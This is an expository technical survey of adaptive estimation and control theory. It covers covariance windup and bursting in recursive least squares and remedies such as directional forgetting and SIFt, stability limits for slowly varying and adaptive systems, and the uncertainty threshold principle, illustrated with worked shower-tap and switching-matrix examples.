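It begins with a quiet period, when the estimates are good and the tap hardly moves. The estimates then drift as small corrections and noise push the slope estimate around, but nobody notices because the tap stays close to notch 5 and the predictions remain accurate. The outburst comes when the estimate has drifted far enough to make the control loop unstable. If the controller responds to each temperature error by turning the tap by the error divided by the estimated slope b̂, every correction multiplies the error by 1 − *b*/b̂. With b̂ at 5, the error disappears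 in one step. With b̂ at 2, it changes sign and grows by half, and with b̂ at −3.3, it grows 2.5 times. The loop is unstable whenever b̂ is below half the true slope, including all negative values.

Finally, the swings move the tap far enough to give the controller the information it needs to relearn the plant. The slope estimate returns to about 5, its entry in P collapses, the swings die out and another quiet period begins. In the shower, one or two large moves are enough. A plant that responds slowly takes longer to relearn, and the swings may do damage in the meantime.

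Windup speeds up the drift phase by raising the gain in the unexcited direction, but bursting can occur without windup. In a constant-step estimator such as LMS, noise also pushes the estimate along poorly excited directions, though more slowly.

### Changing the rate of forgetting

The simplest precaution is a forgetting factor λ very close to 1. Goel and colleagues note that the performance of recursive least squares is often extremely sensitive to λ, and that users typically find a value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error. At 0.9999, 500 quiet steps increase the covariance P by only 5%, but the memory is 10,000 readings long.

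Fortescue, Kershenbaum and Ydstie (1981) instead made λ depend on the prediction error ε:

λₖ = 1 − (1 − φₖᵀKₖ)εₖ²/(N₀r)

Here K is the gain, r the noise variance and N₀ a nominal memory length that the user chooses. When the predictions are nearly perfect, λ is close to 1 and P stops growing. When they are poor, λ falls and the estimator discards old data faster.

This works for a quiet plant only if the measurements also have little noise. Even when the tap is left alone, noise produces squared errors of about r, so the rule gives an average λ of about 1 − 1/N₀. With N₀ = 50, windup is about as fast as with a fixed λ of 0.98. Setting N₀r well above its proper value slows the windup but also slows the response to real changes.

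A second weakness is that one forgetting factor applies to every direction, though different directions may need different rates. *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (Ogri, Satharasi and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a scheme that sets the forgetting rate from the least-known direction. The scheme forgets at full speed while information about that direction is plentiful and stops when that information falls to a threshold. In the paper's example, the regressor varies for one second and is then constant at (1, 1). Information about the difference of the two parameters decays to the threshold, and forgetting stops permanently. Information about the sum then accumulates without limit, so the gain for the sum falls to zero and the estimator can no longer track changes in it. A further rule that restarts forgetting whenever any direction has too much information keeps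 the sum trackable, but information about the difference can then decay to zero.

### Forgetting by direction

Kulhavý and Kárný proposed directional forgetting in 1984. The idea is to discount old information only where new data replace it. Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, analyse a scheme of this kind whose update simplifies to

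Pₖ⁻¹ = Pₖ₋₁⁻¹ + βₖφₖφₖᵀ, with βₖ = λ − (1 − λ)/(φₖᵀPₖ₋₁φₖ)

The quantity φᵀPφ measures how uncertain the prediction is for the current regressor. If it is large, β is close to λ and the reading adds information. If it is below (1 − λ)/λ, β is negative and the update removes information, which keeps the gain from vanishing. In both cases the information matrix changes only along φ, so leaving a tap at notch 5 does not change the slope's entry in P.

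Shin and Lee describe two drawbacks of directional schemes. They generally converge more slowly than exponential forgetting, because the gain stays small in directions where old information remains. In some of them, including the one above, the information matrix has no guaranteed upper limit, even with persistent excitation. Some eigenvalues of P, its values along its principal directions, may then shrink to zero, and the estimator can no longer track changes in those directions.

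### Resetting and bounding P

Other remedies act on P directly. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, mention schemes that reset P periodically to a chosen value or let it return there slowly when there is little excitation. Resetting P to the identity matrix caps the slope's entry at 1, but it also discards the estimator's accumulated information about the temperature at notch 5. The next reading then moves that estimate by half of the prediction error instead of a fiftieth.

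Parkum, Poulsen and Holst (1992) kept every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix P between fixed limits, an algorithm that Stenlund and Gustafsson call selective forgetting. The user has to choose the limits, and once an eigenvalue reaches the upper limit, it no longer reflects how long its direction has gone unobserved.

Constant-trace schemes rescale P after each step so that the sum of its diagonal entries stays fixed. This takes little computation and prevents windup, but it can make the estimator slow to follow changes that do show up in the data. In the quiet shower, the slope's entry gradually takes up almost the whole sum, and the entry for the temperature at notch 5 shrinks roughly as 1/k, as in ordinary least squares. After 500 quiet readings, that entry is 0.002 instead of 0.02. If the cold supply then changes, the estimator follows ten times more slowly than before, although every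 reading carries information about that temperature.

Shin and Lee's own algorithm adds a small fixed amount of information in every direction at each step:

Pₖ⁻¹ = λPₖ₋₁⁻¹ + φₖφₖᵀ + δI

If δ is small enough compared with the initial information, no eigenvalue of P can exceed (1 − λ)/δ, whatever the data. With λ = 0.98 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.2. The added information does not come from any reading, and it lowers the gain slightly in all directions, by about 9% for the temperature at notch 5. But with persistent excitation, the error converges exponentially, as with ordinary exponential forgetting. Shin and Lee show only that the error remains bounded for the directional schemes they compare.

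### Steering P to a target

Stenlund and Gustafsson treat P as something to control. They do so through the Kalman filter's drift covariance Q, which they choose at each step as

Q = P_dφφᵀP_d/(r + φᵀP_dφ)

where P_d is the value that the user wants P to have. This Q is exactly the uncertainty that the reading would remove if P were already equal to P_d. If P is at the target it stays there, and if the data are exciting it converges to the target from elsewhere. With no excitation Q is zero and P stays where it is.

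Their motivating example is a series of flotation tanks joined by control valves. An estimator tracks two parameters of a valve, partly to detect wear. While the tank levels are constant, the data contain very little information about how the flow depends on the valve's position, and windup would make the estimates useless for detecting a fault. In their simulations, the input was poorly exciting around steps 75 and 175. The eigenvalues of P rose in an ordinary Kalman filter with constant Q but stayed near 1 with both their scheme and selective forgetting.

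They accept slower tracking in return. Their estimator keeps its accuracy roughly constant while its speed varies with the excitation, whereas a conventional estimator reacts at a roughly constant speed with varying accuracy. A change during a quiet period therefore takes longer to show up in theirs. They argue that this suits fault detection, where the user wants a fixed false-alarm rate and can tolerate a later alarm when the data are poor.

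### Variable directions and SIFt

Variable-direction forgetting, which Goel and colleagues presented in 2020, finds the principal directions of P at each step and discounts information only along those where the latest regressor has a noticeable component. It therefore needs a matrix decomposition at every step and a threshold for what counts as noticeable. Their analysis omits measurement noise to focus on the loss of excitation.

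Lai and Bernstein's algorithm, whose name stands for subspace of information forgetting, works with the regressor directly. For a single output, the update has two stages. The first adds uncertainty along φ and nowhere else:

P̄ = P + [(1 − λ)/(λφᵀP⁻¹φ)] φφᵀ

The second is the ordinary least-squares update, which uses the new reading to reduce the uncertainty. Cao and Schwartz published this rule for single outputs in 2000. Lai and Bernstein extended it to plants with several outputs and added a filter that ignores any part of the regressor whose squared size is below a threshold ε. Without the filter, a tiny regressor could cause forgetting in a direction it carried almost no information about.

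Even without persistent excitation, the filter keeps every eigenvalue of P at or below (1 − λ)/ε or the largest initial eigenvalue, whichever is greater. With λ = 0.98 and ε = 0.01, (1 − λ)/ε is 2. Exponential forgetting has the same bound when every single regressor is exciting, with the excitation level α in place of ε. Because the filter forgets only in directions with fresh data, Lai and Bernstein found that they could use a smaller λ than usual and follow faster changes.

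The table compares the remedies on the shower after 500 readings with the tap at notch 5. All start with 0.02 in both entries. The Kalman filter's drift covariance is set to give it a memory of 50 readings, the same as forgetting with λ = 0.98. The last column shows the largest shift in the slope estimate that one degree of noise can cause the next time the tap moves slightly.

| Method | Slope's entry in P | Entry for the temperature at notch 5 | Largest shift per degree of noise |
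|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, λ = 0.98 | 490 | 0.02 | 11 |
| Eigenvalues limited to 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0.0004 I | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Added information, δ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.22 |
| Constant trace | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Directional forgetting, target P_d, SIFt | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The Kalman filter's entry also grows, but by Q at each step rather than by a constant factor. It would still grow without limit if the quiet period continued.

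### Proofs without persistent excitation

Guarantees on the size of P are separate from guarantees on the estimation error. For fixed parameters and no noise, Lai and Bernstein prove that the SIFt estimation error stays within a constant multiple of its initial size even if the data are never informative, and that it converges to zero only with persistent excitation. Shin and Lee prove the same two results for their algorithm.

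Ogri and colleagues also include the control loop and allow the model to be slightly wrong. They assume the regressor excites all directions during an initial period and afterwards keeps exciting only a fixed subset of them. Under directional forgetting, the information matrix then stays between positive bounds, and the tracking and parameter errors end up within a limit that depends on the model error. A constant forgetting rate is enough for these bounds. All these theorems assume constant parameters, so none covers a plant that drifts.

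Ogri and colleagues simulated a parameter change in a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system. Their model had 28 candidate terms, only four of which belonged to the true equations. Extra excitation stopped after 100 seconds, and at 250 seconds a damping coefficient jumped from 1.0 to 1.5. By then, uniform forgetting had kept usable information about only 10 of the 28 directions, and the smallest eigenvalue of its information matrix had fallen to about 6.5 × 10⁻¹². Directional forgetting had kept usable information about all 28 directions.

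The tracking error was about 0.038 with both methods, so the loss did not noticeably affect control. At the end of the run, the parameter error was 0.69 with directional forgetting and 0.98 with uniform forgetting. Both rules also allowed a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. A strong penalty reduced the error to 0.18 under directional forgetting but raised it to 2.17 under uniform forgetting. Using the penalty amounts to assuming that most parameters are zero, and it helped directional forgetting because that was true of this plant.

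With weaker penalties, the error under directional forgetting grew while excitation was reduced. Ogri and colleagues attribute this to tracking and numerical errors that can accumulate in the directions without new information, so the estimate can move even though the old information is preserved.

### Windup in large models

The more directions a model has, the more of them are likely to be unexcited. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Koopman models, which describe a nonlinear system by a linear equation in a larger number of variables. The user chooses a dictionary of functions of the system's state, and the model predicts each function's next value as a linear combination of the functions' current values and the inputs, with the coefficients as its parameters.

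Two features of these models make windup more likely. Many functions in a large dictionary are nearly proportional to one another along a typical path, so the data cannot separate their coefficients. Many dictionaries also contain Gaussian bumps, functions that are close to zero except near a particular point. When a robot is far from a bump's centre, even vigorous movement gives almost no information about that bump's coefficients.

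Gu and colleagues simulated a two-wheeled robot for 5,000 steps while wheel slip and friction changed on a schedule the estimator was not given. They tested one dictionary of 22 functions, including 16 bumps, and another of seven, mostly polynomials. With λ = 0.98, plain forgetting drove the norm of P to 2.5 × 10⁴⁶ with the bump dictionary but caused no windup with the polynomial one. Each diagonal entry of P started at 100, and dividing 100 by 0.98 five thousand times gives about 7 × 10⁴⁵. The norm for the bump dictionary is therefore about what one would expect if around a dozen directions had received almost no information during the whole run.

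They compared four remedies. Two use a dead zone, in which the estimator stops forgetting when the prediction error is below a threshold. In the version that Gu and colleagues propose, P stays fixed inside the dead zone but the parameters continue to adapt, while in the older version both stay fixed. The other two remedies are constant trace and SIFt. They also tested each model inside a predictive controller, which at each step chooses the inputs that give the best predicted path over the next 50 steps. The table shows the mean errors.

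| Method | Bumps: one-step prediction | Bumps: tracking | Polynomials: one-step prediction | Polynomials: tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No online learning | 0.0130 | 0.045 | not tested | not tested |
| Plain forgetting | 1.95 | 73.1 | 0.0020 | 0.20 |
| Dead zone, P fixed | 0.0011 | 0.039 | 0.0020 | 36.3 |
| Dead zone, P and parameters fixed | 0.0046 | 0.039 | 0.0020 | 9.7 |
| Constant trace | 0.0056 | 0.043 | 0.0045 | 70.2 |
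| SIFt | 0.0042 | 0.039 | 0.0042 | 0.14 |

On the bump dictionary, the estimator was useless without a remedy, and with any of the remedies it outperformed the model without online learning. On the polynomial dictionary, where there was no windup to prevent, constant trace and SIFt more than doubled the prediction error. Gu and colleagues conclude that these methods keep the estimator from failing numerically when excitation is weak but do not guarantee better predictions.

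The dead zone's threshold also needs careful tuning. On the bump dictionary, raising it from 0.01 to 0.03 increased the error from 0.0011 to 0.0056. At 0.01, the estimator left P unchanged at about 98% of steps on the bump dictionary but at only 3% on the polynomial one, so a threshold that suits one dictionary may seldom take effect on another.

Three methods with polynomial dictionaries had one-step errors of about 0.002 but tracking errors of 0.20, 9.7 and 36.3. The controller uses the model to predict how the robot would respond to untried inputs, but the one-step error measures only how well the model fits the inputs the robot received. Errors in different coefficients can cancel along the recorded path but not elsewhere. In one failed run, the model's coefficients for forward speed had the wrong sign, and the optimizer kept the robot at its minimum speed of zero for most of the run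 while the target moved away.

Gu and colleagues also used recorded flights of a 26-gram flapping-wing robot, fitting a model to one type of manoeuvre, such as pitching, and updating it during another, such as yawing. With λ = 0.995, online learning reduced the prediction error by 23% to 41% when the manoeuvre changed. Plain forgetting did not blow up on these data, and it was usually as accurate as the remedies or slightly more so. When the manoeuvre stayed the same, online learning helped little and sometimes made the predictions worse.

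### Changes that leave no trace in the data

Suppose that during the 500 quiet readings limescale lowers the slope from 5 to 3 degrees per notch, while the supply warms enough to keep the water at 40 degrees at notch 5. The record of tap positions and temperatures then has the same distribution as if nothing had changed, so no estimator that relies on that record alone, including every one in the tables, can detect the change. A remedy for windup keeps the estimator from reacting wildly to the next small disturbance, but it gives no information about a direction that has drifted unobserved.

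The remedies do affect what happens when the tap starts moving again. If the bather returns to alternating between notches 4 and 6, directional forgetting still has a P entry of 0.02 for the slope, so it needs about 50 readings to remove 63% of the error and about 114 to remove 90%. Plain forgetting, with an entry of 490, removes almost all of the error after one reading, leaving about 1 degree per notch from the noise. The large P that made a small nudge dangerous is an advantage when the first move is large. The best value of P depends on how far the slope may have drifted while the tap was still, and the quiet data give no information about that either.

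The alternative is to keep moving the tap on purpose, which makes the control worse. Learning a fixed slope to within 0.5 degrees per notch requires the squares of the tap's displacements from notch 5 to add up to 4. Four readings a whole notch away are enough, with the water 5 degrees too hot or too cold each time. So are 400 readings a tenth of a notch away, with the water half a degree off. The squared temperature errors add up to 100 in both cases.

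If the slope drifts, the bather has to keep moving the tap to track it. When the drift is a random walk whose steps have variance q, a constant wobble of z notches gives a slope estimate with an error variance of about √(qr)/z. If the slope typically changes by 0.02 between readings and the bather wants to know it to within 0.5, the wobble has to be about 0.08 notch, which changes the water temperature by 0.4 degree. If the slope drifts ten times as fast, the wobble has to be ten times as large, and the temperature varies by 4 degrees in either direction.

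## How slow is slow enough for adaptive control (1970–2022)

Accurate parameter estimates do not by themselves keep a control loop stable. The loop can be unstable even if the controller knows the parameters exactly at every moment and always applies a feedback that would stabilise the plant if they never changed again. Engineers call the plant with its parameters fixed at their present values the frozen plant. A system that is stable at every frozen instant is guaranteed to be stable only if something limits how fast it changes, although Desoer (1969), in *Slowly varying system ẋ = A(t)x*, wrote that one would intuitively expect stability at every frozen instant to be enough.

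### Stable at every instant, unstable over time

The intuition holds when the state of the system is a single number, because a number that shrinks by at least a tenth at every step goes to zero, even if the shrinkage varies. But when the state has two or more components, a stable system can enlarge it for a while before shrinking it.

Let A be the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), and B the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5). At each step, one of them multiplies the state. All their eigenvalues are 0.5, so a system that uses only A or only B settles to zero. Starting from (0, 1), A alone gives (1, 0.5), (1, 0.25), (0.75, 0.125) and so on towards zero. Alternating A and B gives (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1.25), (1.5, 0.63), (0.75, 1.81), and after 20 steps the second component is about 37. The product of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of 1.46, so in the long run the state grows by that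 factor every two steps. It grows because A feeds the second component into the first, B feeds the first into the second, and each switch comes before the temporary rise has faded.

The state stops growing if the matrices switch slowly enough. When each matrix acts for two steps at a time, the state still grows by about 12% every four steps, but when each acts for three, it shrinks by about 41% every six steps.

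### Desoer's condition

Desoer credits Rosenbrock with proving that a system is stable if it changes slowly enough and the system frozen at each instant is stable. Desoer's *Slowly varying discrete system xᵢ₊₁=Aᵢxᵢ* (1970) proves this for discrete-time systems. The state decays exponentially if the eigenvalues of all the matrices lie in a disc of radius below 1 and the matrices vary slowly enough. The paper also gives an explicit limit on how fast they can vary. *Instability of slowly varying systems* (1972) shows that a slowly varying system has unbounded solutions if its frozen versions are unstable and stay clear of the stability boundary.

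Carini, Mathews and Sicuranza, in *Sufficient Stability Bounds for Slowly Varying Discrete-Time Recursive Linear Filters*, use an argument that explains why slowness helps. For each stable frozen matrix A there is a weighted size of the state, xᵀQx, that falls by exactly |x|² at every step. The matrix Q solves

AᵀQA − Q = −I

When the system changes, Q changes with it, and the new weights may increase the state's weighted size. The state still decays to zero if Q always changes by less than 1, with some margin, because the decrease in weighted size then outweighs any increase from the new weights.

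In the example, the Q for A and the Q for B differ by about 2.96, so the test fails at every switch. It fails when the system switches at every step and is unstable, but also when the system switches once in a thousand steps and is stable, because the test limits the size of each change and doesn't account for how often changes occur.

Carini and colleagues developed their test for adaptive filters, whose coefficients change as they learn. They found the earlier limits, including Desoer's, "very restrictive", because a filter that met them would learn too slowly for many practical uses. As the frozen system approaches instability, both their limit and Desoer's shrink to zero, but theirs shrinks several orders of magnitude more slowly.

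### An exact threshold to compare with

Hill and Ilchmann (2009), in *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems*, analyse a smoothly changing system whose exact behaviour is known. The state has two components, and one feeds the other with strength 1 while both decay at a rate of 0.1 per second. The direction of this coupling rotates at Ω radians per second. The system frozen at any instant is stable, but their formulas give the rotating system a growth rate of √(Ω(1 − Ω)) − 0.1 per second, so it is unstable when Ω is between about 0.0101 and 0.990.

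Doubling the decay rate to 0.2 raises the lower threshold to about 0.042, roughly four times its previous value. For slow change, the tolerable speed is therefore about proportional to the square of the stability margin. Above 0.990 the system is stable again, because the coupling turns too quickly to keep pushing the state in one direction. So a system that changes too fast for a slow-variation theorem to apply may still be stable.

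Hill and Ilchmann also prove a general criterion. Suppose the frozen systems shrink any state to at most Ke^(−wt) times its initial size after t seconds, and the system's matrix changes by at most L per second. The time-varying system is then stable if

K L ln(min{2, K}) < w²

For the rotating example, the criterion guarantees stability only up to about 0.0006 radians per second, even with the best choice of K and w. This is a seventeenth of the true lower threshold. The criterion has the right quadratic dependence on the margin, but its constant makes the guarantee far too conservative here.

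### Adding an estimator

In an adaptive loop, both the plant and the estimates used to compute the feedback change. According to *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (Miller, 2017), the first general proofs that adaptive controllers could work came around 1980, but those controllers did not tolerate changes in the plant well. Over the next two decades, researchers made small modifications, such as ignoring small errors or confining the estimates to a known set of admissible parameters.

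Kreisselmeier proved stability for drifting plants in *Adaptive control of a class of slowly time-varying plants* (1986). He assumed that the parameters always lie in a known convex set and that each frozen plant in it can be stabilised by feedback. Because the set is convex, moving an estimate from outside it to the nearest point inside never takes the estimate further from the true parameters. The parameters must also vary "sufficiently slowly in the mean", and the average speed he allows depends on the stability margin of the design for a fixed plant.

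Miller restates the technical lemma behind this result. Let A(t) be the matrix of the closed loop at time t. Over any T steps, its changes must add up to no more than

α₀ + α₁√T + α₂T

and only α₂ has to be small. The constant α₀ can absorb a few large jumps. If jumps of size J keep coming every n steps, they add J/n to α₂, so large jumps are allowed if they are rare enough.

The square-root term allows for changes in the estimates. Miller's estimator changes them just enough to fit the latest reading. With a fixed plant and no noise, the squares of these changes add up to at most 2V₀, where V₀ is the initial squared parameter error, however long the estimator runs. The total change over T steps is therefore at most √(2V₀T), so the average change per step tends to zero as T grows.

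Noise weakens this bound, but only in proportion to its size relative to the regressor. If the loop starts to diverge, the regressor grows and the noise matters less, so the estimator learns fastest when stability most depends on it. Stability proofs of this kind therefore do not need persistent excitation.

The lemma gives an explicit limit on α₂. If the powers of each frozen matrix satisfy ‖Aⁱ‖ ≤ 3 × 0.9ⁱ, the limit is about 0.0008 per step. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 raises it to 0.0032, so here too, doubling the margin allows roughly four times the speed.

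Middleton and Goodwin's 1988 proof for time-varying plants also limits variation on average, so it permits rare large jumps. Tsakalis's *Adaptive control of linear time varying plants* (1991) allows infinitely many jumps if they are small in the mean. Slow change can secure performance as well as stability. *Adaptive control of linear time-varying plants* (1987) shows that if the parameters change slowly enough, suitable controller settings make the loop behave almost like a fixed reference model chosen by the designer.

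### Measuring the average

Sung, Patil and Safonov (2020), in *Robustness of Uncertain Switching Nonlinear Feedback Systems against Large Time-Variation*, turn "slow on average" into a number. They measure how much the loop's response changes at each step and average this over the last N steps. The loop stays stable if the average never exceeds

ρ · e ln(s) · s^(1−N) / H

where e is about 2.718. H is the largest response of any frozen closed loop, measured with a discount of σ₀ per step on past inputs, so it is finite only if every frozen loop forgets its inputs quickly enough. The changes carry a smaller discount σ, and s is the ratio σ₀/σ. The number ρ lies between 1/σ and 1.

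For one of their simulated systems, σ is 1.2, σ₀ is 1.44, ρ is 0.9 and H is 4.88. With N = 1, which reproduces a limit Zames and Wang had proved for linear loops, no single change may exceed 0.0913. With N = 5, the average change per step must stay below 0.044, but the changes may be combined into one jump of 0.22 every five steps. Under this formula, even rarer jumps cannot be any larger.

They also prove a more general theorem that allows temporary instability between chosen checkpoints if the state has shrunk enough by the next one. An adaptive controller that switches among candidate feedbacks needs this, because it may briefly try one that destabilises the plant. In the simulation, the changes exceeded 0.0913 on most of the 983 steps, yet the theorem still established stability. But it guarantees only that the state stays below 6,266 times the largest input, which gives little information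 about performance.

*Unified stability criteria for perturbed LTV systems with unstable instantaneous dynamics* (2021) also limits the total variation over intervals and allows the frozen system to be unstable at times.

### Drift as a disturbance

Shahab and Miller (2019), in *A Convolution Bound Implies Tolerance to Time-variations and Unmodelled Dynamics*, show how to establish tolerance of drift without a separate proof for each controller. They start from a controller that satisfies a strong condition on every fixed plant in a set. After T steps, the effect of the initial state must be at most cgᵀ times the size of that state, with g below 1 and the same c and g for every plant. The effects of noise and reference signals must fade at the same rate.

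Many adaptive controllers do not satisfy this condition. A common estimator adds a constant to the denominator of its gain to avoid dividing by zero, which makes it almost inactive when the signals are small. In Miller's example, the controller starts with wrong estimates and an unstable loop. An initial error of one millionth grows at least 44-fold before the estimates change noticeably, and smaller initial errors grow by larger factors, so no single c covers them all. Miller removed the constant and proved the bound without any persistent excitation.

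Shahab and Miller then let the parameters change, with a total variation over any T steps of at most c₀ + εT. They divide time into blocks and treat the plant within each block as fixed, with the drift as an extra disturbance. If the parameters hardly move during a block, the state shrinks. If they move a lot, the state may grow, but only by a limited factor, and the bound c₀ + εT limits the number of such blocks. When ε is small enough, the shrinking outweighs the growth. The argument covers a large class of nonlinear plants and controllers, and it shows that noise has a bounded effect even while the plant drifts.

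The speeds the proof provides are tiny. For a linear plant with c = 2, g = 0.9, parameter vectors no longer than 2, a jump allowance c₀ of 0.1 and a target decay factor of 0.95, ε is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per step. Better choices of c₀ and the target raise it only to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. In a second theorem, a single ε works for jump allowances of any size, but recovery may be slower after larger jumps.

### Gains that follow the excitation

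Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Estimation in Adaptive Control of Time-Varying Systems*, address accuracy as well as stability. Their continuous-time estimator has a matrix of learning rates that plays much the same role as P, with a cap that prevents windup.

The proof assumes that the parameters and their speed are bounded, and that the plant belongs to a class for which standard adaptive designs work when the parameters are constant. The tracking and parameter errors then stay bounded for any regressor and any finite parameter speed. When the learning rates are at their cap, the proven limit on the tracking error is proportional to the square root of the parameters' speed.

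Faster convergence depends on excitation. If the regressor is informative enough during one interval, the errors converge exponentially towards a bounded set for a limited time afterwards. With sufficiently strong persistent excitation, this convergence continues indefinitely. The set is larger when the parameters change faster, and it does not shrink to a point even when they are constant, which Gaudio and colleagues attribute to the structure of their algorithm. In their simulation of an F-16's pitch control, the parameter error fell steadily towards zero, but the parameters were constant, so the simulation did not test tracking.

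### Fast change that does no harm

Nearly all the limits in this section depend on constants such as K, H or c, which describe the closed loop for every plant the controller may have to handle. An engineer who needs adaptive control because the plant is unknown can seldom calculate them. The theorems are more useful for showing what increases tolerance to change, such as a larger stability margin or rarer jumps, than for setting a limit on how fast a particular plant may change.

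Some controllers also work without requiring slow variation. *A New Indirect Adaptive Control Scheme for Time-Varying Plants* explains that the usual schemes need slow change because they treat parameter variation as a disturbance. It proposes a controller structure that can meet its objective exactly for many plants whose parameters vary smoothly, with no other restriction on the variation. *Adaptive Control of Linear Systems with Time-Varying Parameters* (Chen and Astolfi, 2018) places no limit on how fast the parameters can change in linear systems with a certain structure.

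Ye and Song (2022), in *Adaptive Control with Guaranteed Transient Behavior and Zero Steady-State Error*, design a controller that drives the state of a class of nonlinear systems exactly to zero while the parameters change fast, without persistent excitation. The controller estimates a constant in place of the changing parameters and adds enough damping to outweigh the effect of the difference. The design requires knowing how widely the parameters vary and the sign of the input's effect, and that effect must never be zero.

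Some plants can be controlled without estimating their parameters, however fast those parameters change. Suppose the state x changes at the rate θx + bu, where θ is never above 2 and b is never below 1. The feedback u = −3x then makes x shrink by at least a factor of e every second, however θ and b vary within those bounds.

But the method assumes that the controller measures the state continuously. If it measures x only at intervals and holds u fixed in between, as in Guo's sampling result, the same feedback fails once the interval exceeds about 0.8 second, even with θ constant at 2 and b at 1.

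## Systems no feedback law can stabilise (1977–2014)

Showing that one feedback law fails because the controller samples too slowly does not rule out a better law. Proving that no law can succeed is harder, because a feedback law may be any function of the outputs observed so far. Control theorists have found such proofs for a few simple classes of plant, and for most of these classes they also know the exact limit. The limit depends on what the controller does not know and on how much the output can grow before the controller finds out.

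### Parameters that change completely at every step

The earliest of these results concern a plant whose past readings say nothing about its future behaviour. The state x is a single number, which the controller observes exactly, and

xₖ₊₁ = aₖxₖ + bₖuₖ + wₖ

where u is the input and w is noise with variance r. Both a and b take new random values at every step, independent of all earlier ones. The controller knows their means, variances and covariance, but it has to choose u before it sees what a and b do. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed that for such a plant the problem of minimizing a quadratic cost over an unlimited future has no solution if the parameters are too uncertain.

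The threshold takes a few lines to derive. At the moment of choosing u, the state x is a known number, and a and b are independent of everything in the record. The expected square of the next state is therefore

E[a²]x² + 2E[ab]xu + E[b²]u² + r

This is smallest when u = −(E[ab]/E[b²])x, which leaves mx² + r, with

m = E[a²] − (E[ab])²/E[b²]

No other input does better, so under every feedback law the mean square of the state is at least m times its previous value, plus r. If m is 1 or more, the mean square grows without limit. If m is below 1, it settles at r/(1 − m) under the rule above.

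Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, obtained the same threshold by minimizing the growth of the state over all linear rules. Their theorem covers only linear feedback, but the calculation above lets u depend on the record in any way, so nonlinear rules and rules with a long memory do not help either. Ku and Athans (1977), in *Further results on the uncertainty threshold principle*, extended the analysis to a plant with several variables.

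Suppose that a is always 2, so that the state doubles at every step if the controller does nothing, and that b has mean 1 and variance s. Then

m = 4 − 4/(1 + s) = 4s/(1 + s)

which is below 1 only if s is below 1/3. The input's effect may therefore have a standard deviation of at most about 0.58, a little over half its mean. The best input is −2x/(1 + s), which is weaker than the −2x that would cancel the growth if b were always 1. The caution matters, because the rule u = −2x multiplies the mean square by 4s and so fails once s reaches 1/4. At s = 0.3 it makes the mean square grow by 20% a step, while the cautious rule shrinks it by 8%.

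Plants whose states grow more slowly can be stabilised under more uncertainty. For a constant a above 1 and b with mean 1, the variance of b must be below 1/(a² − 1). The standard deviation of b must therefore be below about 2.2 times its mean if the state grows by 10% a step, and below about a tenth of its mean if the state grows tenfold. If b is constant and only a is random, m is the variance of a. The mean of a makes no difference because the controller can cancel it, so a plant whose state grows a hundredfold on average at each step can be stabilised as long as the standard deviation of a is below 1.

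### Unpredictable multipliers in economic policy

These models came partly from economics, where Gregory Chow had proposed linear models with random parameters for planning economic policy. Ku and colleagues explain that the randomness represents unpredictable future changes in key multipliers, which measure how strongly the economy responds to a change such as extra public spending. A policymaker may know the average multiplier well from past data and still not know next year's.

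Ku and colleagues note that when the parameters are too uncertain, the cost of even the best policy grows exponentially with the planning period. Their paper adds a discount factor α, between 0 and 1, which gives later costs less weight. An optimal policy for an unlimited future then exists whenever m is below 1/α, so discounting raises the threshold. But discounting does not change the plant, and its state still grows without limit in mean square if m is above 1.

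With a = 2 again and s = 0.35, m is about 1.037. If the discount factor is 0.9, an optimal policy exists because 1.037 is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Under that policy, the mean square of the state grows by at least 3.7% a step, or at least 38-fold in a hundred steps. The total cost stays finite only because the discount weights shrink faster than the mean square grows. Ku and colleagues concluded that the existence of an optimal policy does not show whether the system is stable under it, and that planners who discount the future need to check stability separately. Heavier discounting widens the range of plants for which the optimal policy is unstable.

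### Two hidden modes

The parameters of most plants have some connection from one step to the next. The coin-toss plant from the first section is a special case of a plant in Guo's survey that switches between two modes:

xₖ₊₁ = Aₖxₖ + uₖ + wₖ

The multiplier is A₁ in one mode and A₂ in the other, and at each step the plant changes mode with probability p. The controller knows p but still cannot see the mode. The plant is stabilisable in mean square exactly when

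(A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) < 1

The condition arises because the controller always learns the mode one step late. It can work out which multiplier has just acted by comparing the new state with the previous state and input. Noise can prevent this only when the state is small, and then there is little danger. But the controller must choose the next input before seeing the next multiplier. If the plant has just been in mode 1, the next multiplier is A₁ with probability 1 − p and A₂ with probability p. As in the coin-toss plant, the input can cancel only the average, now weighted by these probabilities. The remaining variance is (A₂ − A₁)²p(1 − p), and it is the same if the plant has just been in mode 2. As in the threshold principle with a constant b, this variance has to be below 1.

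With p = 0.5, this is the coin-toss condition that A₁ and A₂ differ by less than 2. They may differ by up to 3.3 if p is 0.1, and by up to about 10 if p is 0.01. The limit is also about 10 if p is 0.99, because the plant then changes mode at nearly every step, and a controller that always predicts a change is wrong only once in a hundred steps. The least predictable plants are therefore the hardest to control, and a plant that changes very often can be among the easiest.

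Guo's general theorem allows any finite number of modes, a state with several components, and an input whose effect also depends on the mode. It requires that some linear feedback makes the modes distinguishable from the output. The plant is then stabilisable if and only if a set of matrix equations, one for each mode, has positive definite solutions. For the two symmetric modes above, each equation reduces to

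M = 1 + M(A₂ − A₁)²p(1 − p)

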